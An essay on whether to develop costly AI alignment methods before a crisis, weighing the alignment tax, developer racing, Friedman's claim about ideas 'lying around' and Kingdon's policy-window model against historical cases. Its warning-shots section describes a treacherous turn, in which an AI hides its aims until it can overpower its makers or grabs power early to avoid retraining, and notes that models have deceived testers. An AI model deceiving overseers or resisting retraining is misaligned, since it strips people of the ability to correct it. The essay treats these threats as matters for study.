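# Policy windows, the "ideas lying around" argument, and costly alignment methods

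## The argument for building costly alignment methods before a crisis

Alignment methods are techniques for getting an AI system to pursue what its developers and users intend, or for checking that it does. Costly methods take so much extra money, computing power or time that a company racing its rivals is unlikely to adopt them unprompted, even if they work. One argument for developing some of them anyway is that a serious AI accident could create sudden demand for them, and the people responding will use what already exists. The argument draws on the economist Milton Friedman, who said that what people do in a crisis depends on the ideas "lying around", and on the political scientist John Kingdon, whose model of policymaking includes short "policy windows" in which a proposal is unusually likely to be adopted.

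### The alignment tax

Researchers call the extra cost of an aligned system, compared with an unaligned alternative, its alignment tax. LessWrong's *Alignment Tax* includes developers' time, computing power and lost performance in this cost, as well as money. The earliest use cited in Wiktionary's *alignment tax* is from an August 2019 talk by the computer scientist Paul Christiano, who credited the idea to the AI researcher and writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. Nobody has a reason to deploy the unaligned version if the tax is zero, but if alignment makes a system useless, the choice is between unaligned AI and no AI. Real methods presumably fall in between.

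Machine-learning papers often use the term more narrowly. In *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026), the tax takes two forms, a general decline in a model's abilities and a tendency to refuse harmless requests. Both matter to customers, but in a race, delay probably hurts a developer most. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a paper on the race to build human-level AI, accordingly treats the tax as extra computing and time that slow development.

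A safety measure can work as promised and still eliminate a developer's lead by slowing its work. Buck Shlegeris, in Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*, gives the example of a measure that slows all of a developer's work by 20 per cent. Suppose a company needs twelve more months to finish its next system and its nearest rival needs fifteen. At four-fifths of its normal speed, the company would also need fifteen months.

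A costly method is one whose alignment tax is high enough that competing developers will not adopt it unprompted. Whether a method is costly depends on the developer's circumstances as much as on the engineering. A company two years ahead of its rivals could absorb a 20 per cent tax, and so could a company whose rivals all had to accept it too.

Christiano distinguished two ways of dealing with the alignment tax: make developers and governments more willing to pay it, or reduce it. *Alignment can be the clean energy of AI* is optimistic about reducing it. It lists ten recent examples of alignment work as a competitive advantage, and compares other alignment work to solar power, which fell from $100 per watt in the 1970s to under $0.30. Where the tax falls like this, adoption doesn't depend on a crisis. But the solar comparison also supports early work on expensive methods, since the price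 fell because people kept investing in a technology that was at first far too expensive for ordinary use.

### Why a developer may decline a method that works

A developer that adopts a costly alignment method bears the full cost but gets only part of the benefit. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which an expert panel prepared for governments, points out that many harms from AI fall on third parties, and that companies have less reason to prevent harms that are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. Firms that spend heavily on reducing risk may also fall behind firms that prioritize speed.

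Economists have modelled this for a decade. The survey of earlier work in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) includes a 2016 paper by Armstrong and colleagues, which showed how the value of arriving first can weaken the incentive to be safe. It also includes a 2026 model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms choose how fast to advance while sharing the risk of a disaster. In that model, low risk sustains racing forever and high risk rules it out. This suggests that a crisis could matter by persuading developers that their shared risk is higher than they had thought. But the model also shows that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their capabilities.

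People in a laboratory game behaved much as the models predict. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose between safe and unsafe development while competing with an opponent. They responded to the opponent's last move and to their own position, and those who had fallen behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. Volunteers in a game are very different from a company with a board and lawyers, but the experiment suggests that competition, and not just an appetite for risk, drove the choices.

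The most direct testimony comes from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. It originally committed to pausing development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts. It dropped that commitment in February 2026. Anthropic (2026) explained that it had been able to introduce its May 2025 safeguards on its own, but that stronger ones might prove impossible without collective action. It gave the example of a security standard meant to keep the most capable states from stealing a model, which the research organisation RAND considers currently out of reach. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes one executive as saying that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

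The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and does not commit the company to the industry-wide list unilaterally. Anthropic promises to delay highly capable models if it clearly leads the field. If all its competitors have strong safeguards, it promises to delay such models until it matches them. If a single competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost, the company promises a significant effort to do so, but not necessarily a delay.

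This example calls for caution because a company has an interest in blaming its rivals for a retreat. Anthropic also says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases. Many of the safeguards protect against theft and misuse, so they are only a proxy for alignment methods. Competition doesn't always push companies toward weaker safeguards, either. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that liability, coordination and the value customers place on reliable systems can all change the outcome. Still, a safety-minded company made a public commitment and then loosened it, citing its competitors. Less worried companies probably wouldn't volunteer to adopt more burdensome alignment methods.

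### The premises

The argument for pre-building, meaning the development of a method before there is demand for it, runs as follows.

1. Competing developers will not adopt costly methods under present incentives.
2. A crisis may produce a demand shock, a sudden rise in the willingness of governments, customers or developers to pay for safety.
3. What they adopt at that point depends on what is available.
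4. Their willingness lasts for less time than it takes to develop a method from scratch.
5. A method built early can be kept usable until the crisis comes.

So researchers and their funders should build some costly methods now.

A rough inequality shows where each premise does its work. Let p be the probability of a demand shock. Let a₁ be the chance that developers adopt a method if it is ready when the shock comes, and a₀ the chance if work on it starts only then. With B for the benefit of adoption and C for the cost of building the method and maintaining it, pre-building pays if

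p × (a₁ − a₀) × B > C.

p is the leading factor because the claim about present incentives implies that adoption is close to nil without a shock. The claim about availability implies that readiness affects a₁, and the claim about short windows implies that a₀ is low. If a method decays while unused, a₁ falls, or C rises to cover upkeep. AI systems that sped up alignment research could make it feasible to start after the crisis, but the same speed-up would also lead to the replacement of the models that the older methods were built for.

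The premises justify spending some money on costly methods, but they cannot support a much stronger conclusion, because money spent on methods for a hypothetical crisis is not available for cheap methods that developers might adopt tomorrow. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) sets out five scenarios that differ in how much political will exists. The most favourable one, with strong international cooperation, allows about ten years for safety work. In a less favourable one, a leading company uses a lead of two to nine months, and in a still less favourable one, a small team inside a company has a limited share of the computing power and little support from management. Greenblatt puts the risk of an AI takeover at 7 per cent in the best scenario and 75 per cent in the worst. Yet he would direct most effort at the company with a few months' lead and at the small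 internal team, where expensive methods have little chance of being adopted. Someone could accept all five premises and still agree with him about how to spend most of the budget.

The premise about availability also has a problem, because a developer may consider an available method but choose a worse one that is easier to explain. Shlegeris distinguishes between improving safety technology, so that a developer gets more safety for each unit of usefulness it gives up, and enlarging the developer's "safety budget", the amount of usefulness it will give up. A demand shock looks like a larger budget. But he warns that if the pressure comes from regulators, the public or poorly informed staff, the developer will try to satisfy them, and whether it adopts a method will then depend only weakly on how much safety the method provides. It may matter more whether outsiders can understand and verify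 the method, or whether some constituency likes it.

### Warning shots, and the view that none would come

Most discussion of a possible demand shock in AI safety is about warning shots, meaning AI failures short of catastrophe that could persuade people that worse is possible. The EA Forum's entry *Warning shot* instead reserves the term for a global catastrophe that reduces the risk of extinction by increasing concern. It calls lesser events "warning signs", but notes that people often use the terms interchangeably. Under either definition, an event is a warning shot partly because of its effect on the audience. The pseudonymous writer Gwern raised this as an objection after Microsoft's Bing chatbot behaved erratically in 2023. In a remark that a reader quotes in the comments on *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*, he wrote that a warning shot "is a conclusion, not a fact or observation".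 By definition nothing terrible has happened yet, so some people can see a warning where others see a minor, easily patched bug.

An older view in the field, associated especially with Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, held that useful warnings were unlikely. An AI capable of overpowering its makers would also be able to see that a failed early attempt would get it shut down or retrained, so it would behave well until it could win. Observers would think all was fine until very shortly before they lost. Bostrom named this the treacherous turn. If this is right, preparing for a demand shock is close to pointless, because p is near zero and all safety work has to come before any public failure.

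The 2026 forum post *Preparing for a warning shot* gives several reasons why that picture now looks less likely. Developers retrain and replace models often, so a model that expects to lose its present goals might make an early, clumsy bid for power while it still has them. Capabilities are uneven, so a system that excels at one task may misjudge its chances at another. Progress could stall or slow, leaving more time for partial failures. Models have already deceived their testers and behaved in other unexpected ways without causing a catastrophe, which has changed the debate. The post concedes that none of this makes a clear warning likely, and adds that a model confident of passing its goals on to its successors might prefer to wait.

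Yudkowsky has partly revised his old position. *Will there be warning shots?*, which he and Nate Soares wrote in August 2025 as an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, answers "Maybe". They still maintain that a superintelligence would give no warning. They expect any warning shot to come from a much weaker system, and think people may draw the wrong lesson from it. If a terrorist used AI to make a bioweapon, for instance, AI companies might say that this proved the need to build better defensive AI quickly. This leaves p above zero and shifts the doubt to how people would respond to a warning shot.

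### From ready laws to ready methods

Both texts urge preparation. *Preparing for a warning shot* treats a public failure as a chance to change the politics, because governments find it easier to respond to a demonstrated failure than to a predicted one. It cites Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who has said he would favour much stronger action if there were better evidence of imminent danger and enough detail about the danger to write rules. Yudkowsky and Soares draw a parallel with the invasion of Iraq. Some members of the American government already wanted to remove the Iraqi regime, and the September 11 attacks gave them an opening, although Iraq had little to do with the attacks. The example shows that a crisis can help people carry out a plan they already had, even when the plan is a poor response to that crisis.

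Yudkowsky and Soares want people to be ready to halt the race towards superintelligence. Jess Whittlestone, in *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*, likewise recommends drafting blueprints for regulation that has no chance today but might after an incident. Most writing of this kind concerns laws and plans, and applying it to technical methods is a considerable further step. A draft law needs revision as politics changes, but a technical method has to run on a particular model, and engineers must have already shown that it works on systems like the ones in use when the crisis arrives.

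Yudkowsky and Soares come closest to this step in their account of Apollo 1, the spacecraft whose crew died in a cabin fire in 1967. The shock was useful because NASA's engineers already understood the craft well enough to find the probable causes and change the design. Six of the seven Apollo craft later sent to land on the moon did so. Yudkowsky and Soares think AI developers lack comparable understanding, since they retrain a misbehaving model until the behaviour becomes rare, without learning what produced it. That supports technical work before a crisis, though for Yudkowsky and Soares it is mainly a reason for developers to stop.

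Others doubt that the demand will come. In *The myth of AI "warning shots" as cavalry*, Elmore (2025) dismisses the hope that a disaster will bring easy support as a fantasy. Soares argued earlier, in *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much* (2022), that if the COVID pandemic could not get governments to ban risky virus research, an AI accident would hardly do better against much stronger commercial interests. Commenters replied with cases where governments did act forcefully, such as the September 11 attacks and the Y2K computer bug.

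Settling that dispute requires more systematic evidence than single examples. Political scientists' studies of what follows disasters bear on the premise that a crisis may raise demand, and their studies of how officials choose among proposals bear on the premise about availability. Comparing the window with the time a method needs requires measurements of how long public and official attention lasts and histories of how long technologies took to develop. Safety devices that governments required after accidents are especially useful here, because one can ask how far along each device was when the accident happened. Whether a method can be kept usable is a technical question, and the evidence comes from tests on newer models than those the method's inventors worked with. The 2026 attack involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, bears on both demand and availability,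 and readers of *Preparing for a warning shot* have already said it looks like the kind of event the post described.

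## Friedman's claim and how often it has held

Milton Friedman's remark about ideas "lying around" comes from his 1982 preface to *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962), his book arguing for a much smaller state. People often date it earlier. A page by UNDP, the United Nations' development agency, dates it to 1962, and Pluralistic's *Ideas Lying Around* (2023) dates it to 1972. In 1962, when most intellectuals considered Friedman an eccentric, the remark would have been a bold forecast, but he wrote it when Ronald Reagan was president, looking back on a change of opinion and trying to explain it.

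Friedman thought experience, much more than books, had changed people's minds: the disappointments of Russia and China, the Vietnam War, failed social programmes, inflation and high taxes. He thought a book like his could give readers something to argue about at leisure, but its more basic use was to keep options open during the long periods when nothing could change. "Only a crisis", actual or perceived, "produces real change", he wrote, and what people do then will "depend on the ideas that are lying around". He saw his job as developing alternatives and keeping them available "until the politically impossible becomes politically inevitable".

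The passage combines a claim about history (real change happens only in crises), a claim about what decides the response (the ideas available) and a piece of advice (keep alternatives alive). The claim about history is the weakest. Almost any reform can count as the product of a "perceived" crisis, and even then there are exceptions. In its March 2008 plan for overhauling financial regulation, the US Treasury traced earlier overhauls to the Civil War, the Depression and the savings and loan scandal. But as emptywheel's *The Rhetoric of More of the Same* (2008) points out, it also listed an exception, the law that repealed the Depression-era separation of banks from other financial firms. The argument for pre-building requires only the weaker claim that a crisis may raise demand.

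The weak version of Friedman's claim about available ideas is that nobody can adopt a proposal that doesn't exist, which is close to a truism. The strong version is that existing proposals largely determine what people adopt, so whoever prepares best will usually win. Only the strong version makes preparation look exceptionally worthwhile.

### Friedman's own proposals

Friedman's record is a good test of this because he wrote his list of proposals before he knew which would succeed. *Capitalism and Freedom* names fourteen government activities that he thought unjustifiable, from farm price supports to peacetime conscription. In the 1982 preface he counted only one as gone, the draft, and he didn't regard even that victory as final. He gave the same count in 2006, in *An Interview with Milton Friedman*, when his interviewer suggested that much of the book had come true.

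The draft fits Friedman's theory best. He had been arguing for a volunteer army since 1956, and the Vietnam War gave people a reason to listen. In a debate at the University of Wisconsin in the late 1960s, his opponent tried to embarrass him by reading out the fourteen items. The students enjoyed it until the opponent reached conscription, when they applauded Friedman. Richard Nixon promised to end the draft in his 1968 campaign, then appointed a commission, with Friedman as a member, that recommended a volunteer force. Conscription ended in 1973. According to Saylor Academy's *Milton Friedman*, he once called his part in this his proudest accomplishment. But the war was a crisis that lasted years, and millions of young men had a personal interest in the outcome, a constituency that few technical proposals have.

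Floating exchange rates look at first like an even bigger success. Under the postwar Bretton Woods system, governments fixed their currencies' values against the dollar. Friedman first argued in print for floating rates in 1948, when, as the economist Tavlas notes, the profession overwhelmingly supported fixed rates. He made the full case in a 1953 essay. A run of balance-of-payments crises then persuaded many economists that he had a point, and in March 1973 Japan and the main continental European countries let their currencies float. George Shultz, a friend and former Chicago colleague of Friedman's, was US Treasury secretary at the time. In an essay for the Hoover Institution, he recalls how useful he found Friedman's ideas in office.

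Economists who have studied the change give the idea less credit. Laidler (1988) denies that the change came from reforms guided by academic arguments, though he accepts that those arguments played some part. MacDonald calls the move a reaction to events that nobody had planned. A currency floats when its government stops defending a fixed rate, so this could have happened even if no economist had recommended it. Friedman's argument may have mattered more afterwards, by giving governments a reason not to rebuild the old system.

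The negative income tax did worse. Friedman wanted the tax authority to pay people whose incomes fell below a threshold, in place of existing welfare programmes. By 1969 welfare rolls were rising fast, and Nixon proposed a version of the idea, which his adviser Daniel Patrick Moynihan championed inside the White House. The House of Representatives passed it in 1970, but it failed in the Senate, where some members thought it too generous and others not generous enough. Friedman himself came to oppose the bill. The proposal lacked a majority even though the idea was ready, there was demand for reform and a president backed it. In 1975 Congress created a related tax credit that tops up the pay of low earners but gives nothing to people without work.

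In Chile, a group of economists, many of them trained at the University of Chicago, had drafted a free-market programme before the army seized power in September 1973. The junta at first followed only part of it. When Friedman visited in March 1975, annual inflation was above 300 per cent. He met the dictator, Augusto Pinochet, and recommended a rapid cut in government spending and money creation. Within weeks Pinochet had put economists from the Chicago group in charge of economic policy. There was no parliament to block their programme, and the unions and parties that might have stopped it no longer could.

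The 2008 financial crisis, which Friedman did not live to see, also tested his claim. In the 2006 interview, he said that his favourite monetary proposal, permanently freezing the total of currency and bank reserves, had zero chance of being adopted unless there was "another catastrophe like the Great Depression". The 2008 crisis was the nearest thing to one since the 1930s, but the Federal Reserve, America's central bank, roughly doubled that total within about four months. It was acting on another of his ideas. He and Anna Schwartz had shown that the money supply fell by a third between 1929 and 1933, and they blamed the Federal Reserve for allowing it. Both of Friedman's ideas were lying around in 2008, and officials chose the one that addressed the immediate danger.

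### The bank rescue of 2008

In June 2026 the Substack writer gabsherm applied Friedman's reasoning to AI policy in *The Pre-Positioning Problem*. gabsherm argues that proposals written beforehand, together with relationships and trusted people, almost entirely determine the content of crisis legislation. The leading example is the Troubled Asset Relief Program (TARP), the $700 billion American bank rescue. gabsherm says its terms came largely from a three-page proposal that the Treasury had drafted months before the crisis hit.

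The essay by gabsherm confuses the Treasury's "Break the Glass" plan with the three-page draft bill the Treasury later sent to Congress. Early in 2008 Henry Paulson, the Treasury secretary, asked his staff to prepare for things getting worse. Swagel (2009), who wrote the resulting memo with his colleague Neel Kashkari, recalls more than a dozen versions in March and April. The memo, which became known as the "Break the Glass" plan, envisaged a $500 billion fund and offered four options: buy the banks' bad mortgage assets, insure those assets, buy stakes in the banks, or refinance risky mortgages. The Treasury sent the draft bill to Congress on 20 September, five days after the investment bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy. The Los Angeles Times' *Bailout tab* gives the bill's length as two and a half pages. CNNMoney's *Paulson's 3-page plea for $700B* also confuses the two documents.

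The memo didn't predate the crisis either. Swagel dates the first phase of the crisis from August 2007. He says the Treasury took several lessons from the collapse of another investment bank, Bear Stearns, in March 2008, and one was that it had better start on contingency plans. So a smaller failure prompted preparation for a larger one. That is encouraging for the pre-building argument in one way, since an AI incident too minor to change any law might still persuade somebody to pay for preparation.

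Congress then took two weeks to pass the bill. The House rejected it by 228 to 205 on 29 September, share prices fell by almost 9 per cent that day, and the House passed an amended version by 263 to 171 on 3 October. The core of the Treasury's request survived, but Congress released the money in stages and added limits on executive pay, several layers of oversight and a claim on the future gains of participating firms.

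The Treasury's next decision fits Friedman's claim less well. Paulson had asked for the money to buy mortgage assets, his preferred option from the memo, but the Treasury dropped that plan within days of the vote. *Bank Capital, Phase 1* (Jester, Nason and Norton, 2018) describes the reasons from inside the department. The Treasury would have had to price more than 20,000 different mortgage-backed securities. Test auctions for even a few hundred million dollars' worth would probably have had to wait until December, while banks held an estimated $2 trillion in distressed assets. Buying shares in the banks was simpler and would have a larger effect per dollar, because each dollar of new capital could support between $8 and $12 of lending.

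The memo had also included buying stakes, but that plan was far from ready. Treasury staff had been designing a scheme in which the government would match whatever banks raised from private investors. By October there were hardly any private investors left, so that design was useless. The staff wrote new terms in four days, and on 13 October the heads of the nine largest banks accepted them. This was legal because Congress had let the secretary buy any financial instrument he judged necessary for stability, after consulting the chairman of the Federal Reserve. Jester and colleagues had doubted the asset plan from the start and wanted the authority to be broad.

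The months of preparation gave officials a shared list of options and a rough sum of money, but not a working programme, and the option they had planned to lead with took too long to carry out. For the share purchases, a₀ in the earlier inequality (the chance of adoption when work starts only after the shock) turned out to be high, so preparation made less difference than gabsherm suggests. But the Treasury was writing a contract, and four days would not be enough to develop and test a new method for monitoring an AI model. The case can't show how much advance work such a method would need.

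Critics said at the time that the better idea was already available. CEPR (2008), an American think tank, argued that Paulson could easily have built his plan around putting capital directly into the banks, as nearly every economist writing on the subject recommended. Swagel replies that a proposal to buy stakes in banks would have received no Republican votes in the House, and that Democrats would not have passed it alone. If he's right, the better idea was well known but politically impossible until Congress had passed a worse one.

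### A consumer agency, a surveillance law and a cybersecurity commission

Elizabeth Warren's proposal for a consumer finance agency comes much closer to Friedman's picture. In the summer of 2007 Warren, then a Harvard law professor, pointed out in *Unsafe at Any Rate* that Americans could not buy a toaster with a one-in-five chance of burning the house down but could take out a mortgage with the same chance of putting the family on the street. She wanted a commission to check financial products for safety, modelled on the one that already checked toasters. She did not expect quick action. The financial industry had given $133 million to political campaigns in five years.

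Warren kept promoting the idea, as what Kingdon calls a policy entrepreneur would. She had tried it out on a research group before publishing it, according to the Tobin Project's *Considering a Financial Product Safety Commission* (2009). The presidential candidate John Edwards put it in his platform, according to Democracy's *A Proposal to Protect Your Wallet*. In November 2008, weeks after the crash, Warren and Tyagi repeated the toaster comparison in *Protect Financial Consumers* (2008). Members of both houses introduced bills in March 2009, and by that summer the Obama administration had its own version, according to *Financial Product Safety Commission notes and sources* (2009).

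The proposal still nearly failed. Mother Jones' *Elizabeth Warren* (2009) reported that the drive for financial reform seemed to be fading by October 2009. Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in July 2010, eighteen months into Obama's presidency, although Friedman elsewhere gave a new government only six to nine months to make major changes. Katherine Porter, a law professor who contributed to the Tobin Project collection, agreed that the country needed an agency but thought the regulator of medicines was a better model, because a loan, like a drug, can help one person and ruin another. Congress also changed the design, choosing a bureau inside the Federal Reserve with a single director instead of Warren's commission. It kept Warren's diagnosis and the basic idea of one agency devoted to borrowers.

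The Patriot Act, which gave American investigators wider surveillance powers after the September 11 attacks, is gabsherm's example of proposals that had been waiting for enough political will. President Bush signed it 45 days after the attacks. Some of the powers had been proposed before. After the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, the Clinton administration asked for broader authority to tap a suspect's calls across several phones, but Congress left it out of the law it passed in 1996. In 2001 the Justice Department already had officials who knew what they wanted. It is harder to establish how much of the final text came from old drafts, and gabsherm's word "backbone" may be too strong. Congress also set many of the surveillance powers to expire at the end of 2005, which suggests that some members saw them as an emergency response and were not ready to make them permanent.

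gabsherm's last case is cybersecurity, and its figures need correcting. In March 2020 the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which Congress had created to devise a strategy for defending American networks, published 82 recommendations. Nine months later it emerged that hackers had broken into government agencies and companies through software made by SolarWinds. In March 2022 Congress passed a law requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cyber incidents, as the commission had recommended. According to gabsherm, roughly 80 per cent of the recommendations "were implemented" within five years.

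That number fits the commission's 2024 assessment only if nearly implemented recommendations count as implemented. *2025 Annual Report on Implementation* (Ma, 2025) lists 48 per cent of the recommendations as fully implemented that year and another 32 per cent as close to it. A year later, at the actual five-year mark, the figures were 35 and 34 per cent. Nearly a quarter of the completed recommendations had lost that status. For instance, the government had revived a centre for combining intelligence on cyber threats, but announced its closure in August 2025. A crisis may help to get a measure adopted, but the measure still needs continued funding afterwards.

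Congress had also started adopting the commission's proposals before the SolarWinds breach became public. Two days earlier, both houses had passed the annual defence bill, which created a national cyber director, one of the commission's main proposals. The share of recommendations fully implemented then rose by between seven and ten percentage points a year until 2024, with no obvious jump. The incident-reporting law came fifteen months after SolarWinds, by which time a ransomware attack had shut a major fuel pipeline and Russia had invaded Ukraine. The commission's biggest advantage was probably that it included sitting members of Congress, who could put its recommendations into bills themselves. gabsherm acknowledges that in all three cases the successful proposals came through relationships inside government, which suggests that outsiders may need more than a good document.

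### What else has to be ready

gabsherm also cites a March 2026 report from Chatham House, the British foreign affairs institute, as arguing that policies must be in position before a crisis. It is by Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026), and its title is *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*. They do recommend preparing "off-the-shelf" treaty frameworks, with agreed limits on unacceptable risks built in. They think that rapid progress on global AI governance may become possible only when the cost of doing nothing grows too large to ignore. But they say plainly that a crisis guarantees neither progress nor good policy.

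Wilkinson and colleagues draw their evidence from the 2008 financial crisis, the 2017 WannaCry ransomware attack and the COVID-19 pandemic. They conclude that the response to a crisis depends on how people frame the event, whether anyone has legitimate authority to act, whether channels for coordination already exist, and whether the main players' incentives align. A finished proposal doesn't supply any of these. In their cases, governments did best when they could rely on existing institutions, expertise and monitoring systems, all of which take longer to build than a proposal takes to write.

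Their technical recommendations come closest to building alignment methods in advance. They want governments and companies to have tools ready for shutting down a model, interrupting a failure as it spreads and distributing fixes. They don't discuss who would develop methods that slow a company down in normal times. Chatham House suggests drafting treaties now and leaving difficult questions, such as enforcement, for later. This makes drafting easier, but negotiators would then have to settle the hardest questions during an emergency. The Treasury did something similar with nine banks in four days, but the United States and China would presumably need longer.

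### Objections to the theory

Naomi Klein, a Canadian journalist, made Friedman's passage central to her book *The Shock Doctrine* (2007). She argues that governments and their advisers exploit the confusion after coups, wars and disasters to impose policies that voters would reject in calmer times. Her model case is Chile, but she also cites New Orleans after Hurricane Katrina in 2005. Friedman called the destruction of the city's schools an opportunity to reform education radically, and the state later replaced most of the public schools with privately run ones.

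According to the Washington Examiner's *Milton Friedman's arguments will never age*, Friedman usually answered critics of his visit to Chile by saying that he had also advised China's leaders, with far better results. This defends his advice but doesn't answer Klein, who objects to how the policies were introduced. A better reply is that anyone can use a crisis to introduce policies. Pluralistic calls Friedman a monster but endorses his claim about crises, and Warren used the same approach against the banks. Some policies introduced this way, such as ending the draft, were also popular.

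Because anyone can use a policy window, a well-prepared bad idea has the same advantage as a well-prepared good one, as the invasion of Iraq showed. People who develop alignment methods in advance can reduce this problem by publishing them early, along with their costs and known failures, so that others can argue about them before anyone is frightened. Warren's proposal was public for three years before it became law, a test that the Chicago economists' programme did not go through.

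A different objection is that economic orthodoxy survived the 2008 crash. The crash seemed to discredit the belief that lightly regulated markets correct themselves, and there were plenty of rival theories, yet within a few years many governments were cutting spending and policy was largely based on the old ideas again. Colin Crouch, a British sociologist, attributes this to corporate power. Governments needed the big banks, so the banks could still shape policy after the crisis. The historian of economics Philip Mirowski emphasises organisation. Free-market thinkers had a network of institutes with responses ready, while their opponents assumed that the crisis itself would change people's minds. The political economist Mark Blyth, whom Wilkinson and colleagues cite, stresses authority. He argues that facts alone don't discredit a theory because somebody has to decide what they mean, and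 after 2008 the people with that authority recast a crisis of private banks as one of government debt.

Mirowski's explanation, that the other side was better prepared, is close to Friedman's own theory. Crouch's and Blyth's are harder to reconcile with it, because on their accounts a rival idea can be ready and still lose to people with more power or standing. Friedman himself said something similar about the Depression. In the 2006 interview he complained that the Federal Reserve had caused the disaster but the public had blamed business, because the authorities had an interest in telling it that way. So in his view, most people drew the wrong lesson from the largest economic crisis of the century and believed it for decades.

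In Friedman's defence, the 2008 crisis did change a good deal of specific policy, if not the broad theory behind it. Wilkinson and colleagues credit it with new international capital rules for banks and a new body to monitor financial stability, and the United States got its consumer agency. Crises may be better at introducing particular instruments than at overturning the ideas of the people in charge. Alignment methods are instruments, so this mildly supports building them in advance. But a method that slows a company by a fifth threatens something its owners, and perhaps its government, care about very much, so Crouch's objection applies fully to it.

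The most damaging objection is that the examples are chosen from successes. Writers usually start from a famous law and trace it back to an earlier proposal. Most laws have one, so this method nearly always finds a match, and it leaves out every proposal that was equally ready but was never adopted. Warren herself said when her bureau opened in 2011 that few ideas from journals like *Democracy* become law, as reported in the Washington Free Beacon's *We Got a Vast, Unaccountable, Unconstitutional Agency Because Elizabeth Warren Compared Mortgages* (2017).

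Two of the cases don't have this problem, because somebody wrote a full list in advance. By Friedman's own strict count, one of the fourteen items on his list was adopted in 44 years. For the Solarium Commission's list, the share was 35 per cent after five years, and 48 per cent at its peak. The two rates can't be compared fairly, because Friedman wanted to abolish large programmes with powerful beneficiaries, while the commission mostly wanted Congress to strengthen agencies it already had. Costly alignment methods look more like Friedman's items in that somebody powerful loses if they are adopted. Neither list shows how much a crisis helps, because nobody recorded which items were ready before each shock and then counted how many passed after it. Ma's report has the start of such a record, a category for recommendations that nobody expects to move soon but that are ready "if future crises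 spur action". In 2025, two of the original 82 were in it.

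## Kingdon's model of how a proposal is adopted

Friedman didn't explain how an idea that is lying around becomes law. John Kingdon tried to in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), drawing on some 240 interviews with people involved in American federal policy on health and transport. He concluded that problems, proposals and political conditions develop largely separately, and that a proposal has a real chance only during the short periods when somebody can bring all three together.

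### The garbage can

Kingdon adapted a theory about universities. *A Garbage Can Model of Organizational Choice* (Cohen, March and Olsen, 1972) described organisations whose members have no consistent goals, don't fully understand how the place works, and drift in and out of decisions. In Cohen and colleagues' account, problems, solutions, people and occasions for a decision (a contract to sign, a post to fill) arrive on their own schedules, so decisions often don't follow the usual picture of starting with a problem and moving through a list of options to a choice. They compared each occasion to a garbage can into which people throw whatever problems and solutions they have with them, so the outcome depends on what happens to be in the can. Solutions can therefore come before problems. For example, a company that sells computers goes looking for work that a computer could do instead of waiting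 for a payroll department to complain.

They simulated this on a computer with ten decision-makers, ten decisions and twenty problems, in 324 variations. On average, the simulated organisations made nine of the ten decisions but left 12.3 of the twenty problems unsolved. The organisations made many decisions before any problem had become attached to them, or after the problems had moved to another decision. With a light workload, 55 per cent of decisions resolved a problem, compared with 30 per cent with a moderate workload and 36 per cent with a heavy one. A crisis adds to an organisation's workload, so this gives some reason to expect a crisis to produce decisions that leave the underlying problem unsolved.

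The simulation doesn't test the theory's most important claim for pre-building, that solutions often exist before the problems they end up addressing. To keep the program simple, Cohen and colleagues replaced the various solutions with a single number for how efficiently effort turned into results. The claim about solutions rests on their observations of real organisations, mainly seven studies of universities.

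### Three streams and a window

Kingdon kept problems and solutions as separate streams and combined the people and the occasions into a politics stream. In the Brookings Institution report *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption*, Signé (2026) thinks this let Kingdon focus on the content of policy instead of how organisations work.

The problem stream is the process by which officials come to see a condition as something they should deal with. A worsening statistic, a sudden disaster or complaints about an existing programme can prompt this. A condition can last for decades without counting as a problem. Mucciaroni, in *The garbage can model and the study of the policy-making process*, gives the example of poverty, which stayed off the American agenda until the 1960s because people believed that nothing could be done about it or that the poor were to blame.

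The policy stream consists of specialists and their proposals. In a passage reprinted in the University of Utah's *Garbage Can*, Kingdon describes researchers, congressional staff, budget officials and interest-group analysts trying out ideas on one another over lunch, in papers and at hearings. He compared this to the "primeval soup" in which molecules collided and combined before life began. Most new proposals recombine old ideas. Specialists float a proposal, hear the objections, amend it and float it again, often for years, until the people who matter are used to it. Kingdon called this process "softening up", and Friedman spent seventeen years doing it to build support for a volunteer army.

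The politics stream covers elections, changes of administration, the strength of organised interests and what politicians take to be the national mood.

A change in the problem stream or the politics stream can open a policy window. When a problem opens the window, officials look for a proposal that would deal with it, and when politics does, a new government looks for proposals that fit its promises. Cairney and Jones (2016), in *Kingdon's Multiple Streams Approach*, cite a test of this by Howlett (1998), who used data on what the Canadian government paid attention to. He found that windows following regular events, such as elections, were far more common than windows that opened at random. A method that is ready could therefore enter law through a change of government or a scheduled bill, as well as after the kind of disaster that supporters of pre-building usually have in mind. The Solarium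 Commission's proposal for a cyber director, for example, became law through the annual defence bill.

Somebody still has to attach the proposal to the problem while politics allows it to pass. Kingdon called this coupling, and policy entrepreneurs do most of it. Power to Persuade's *Tips for policy success* quotes Kingdon as saying that they "lie in wait in and around government with their solutions at hand". They are often flexible about which problem they attach a proposal to. Kingdon described how supporters of urban mass transit presented it as an answer to traffic congestion, then to pollution, then to energy shortages. But he also compared entrepreneurs to surfers waiting for a big wave, because they can't create the opportunities they use.

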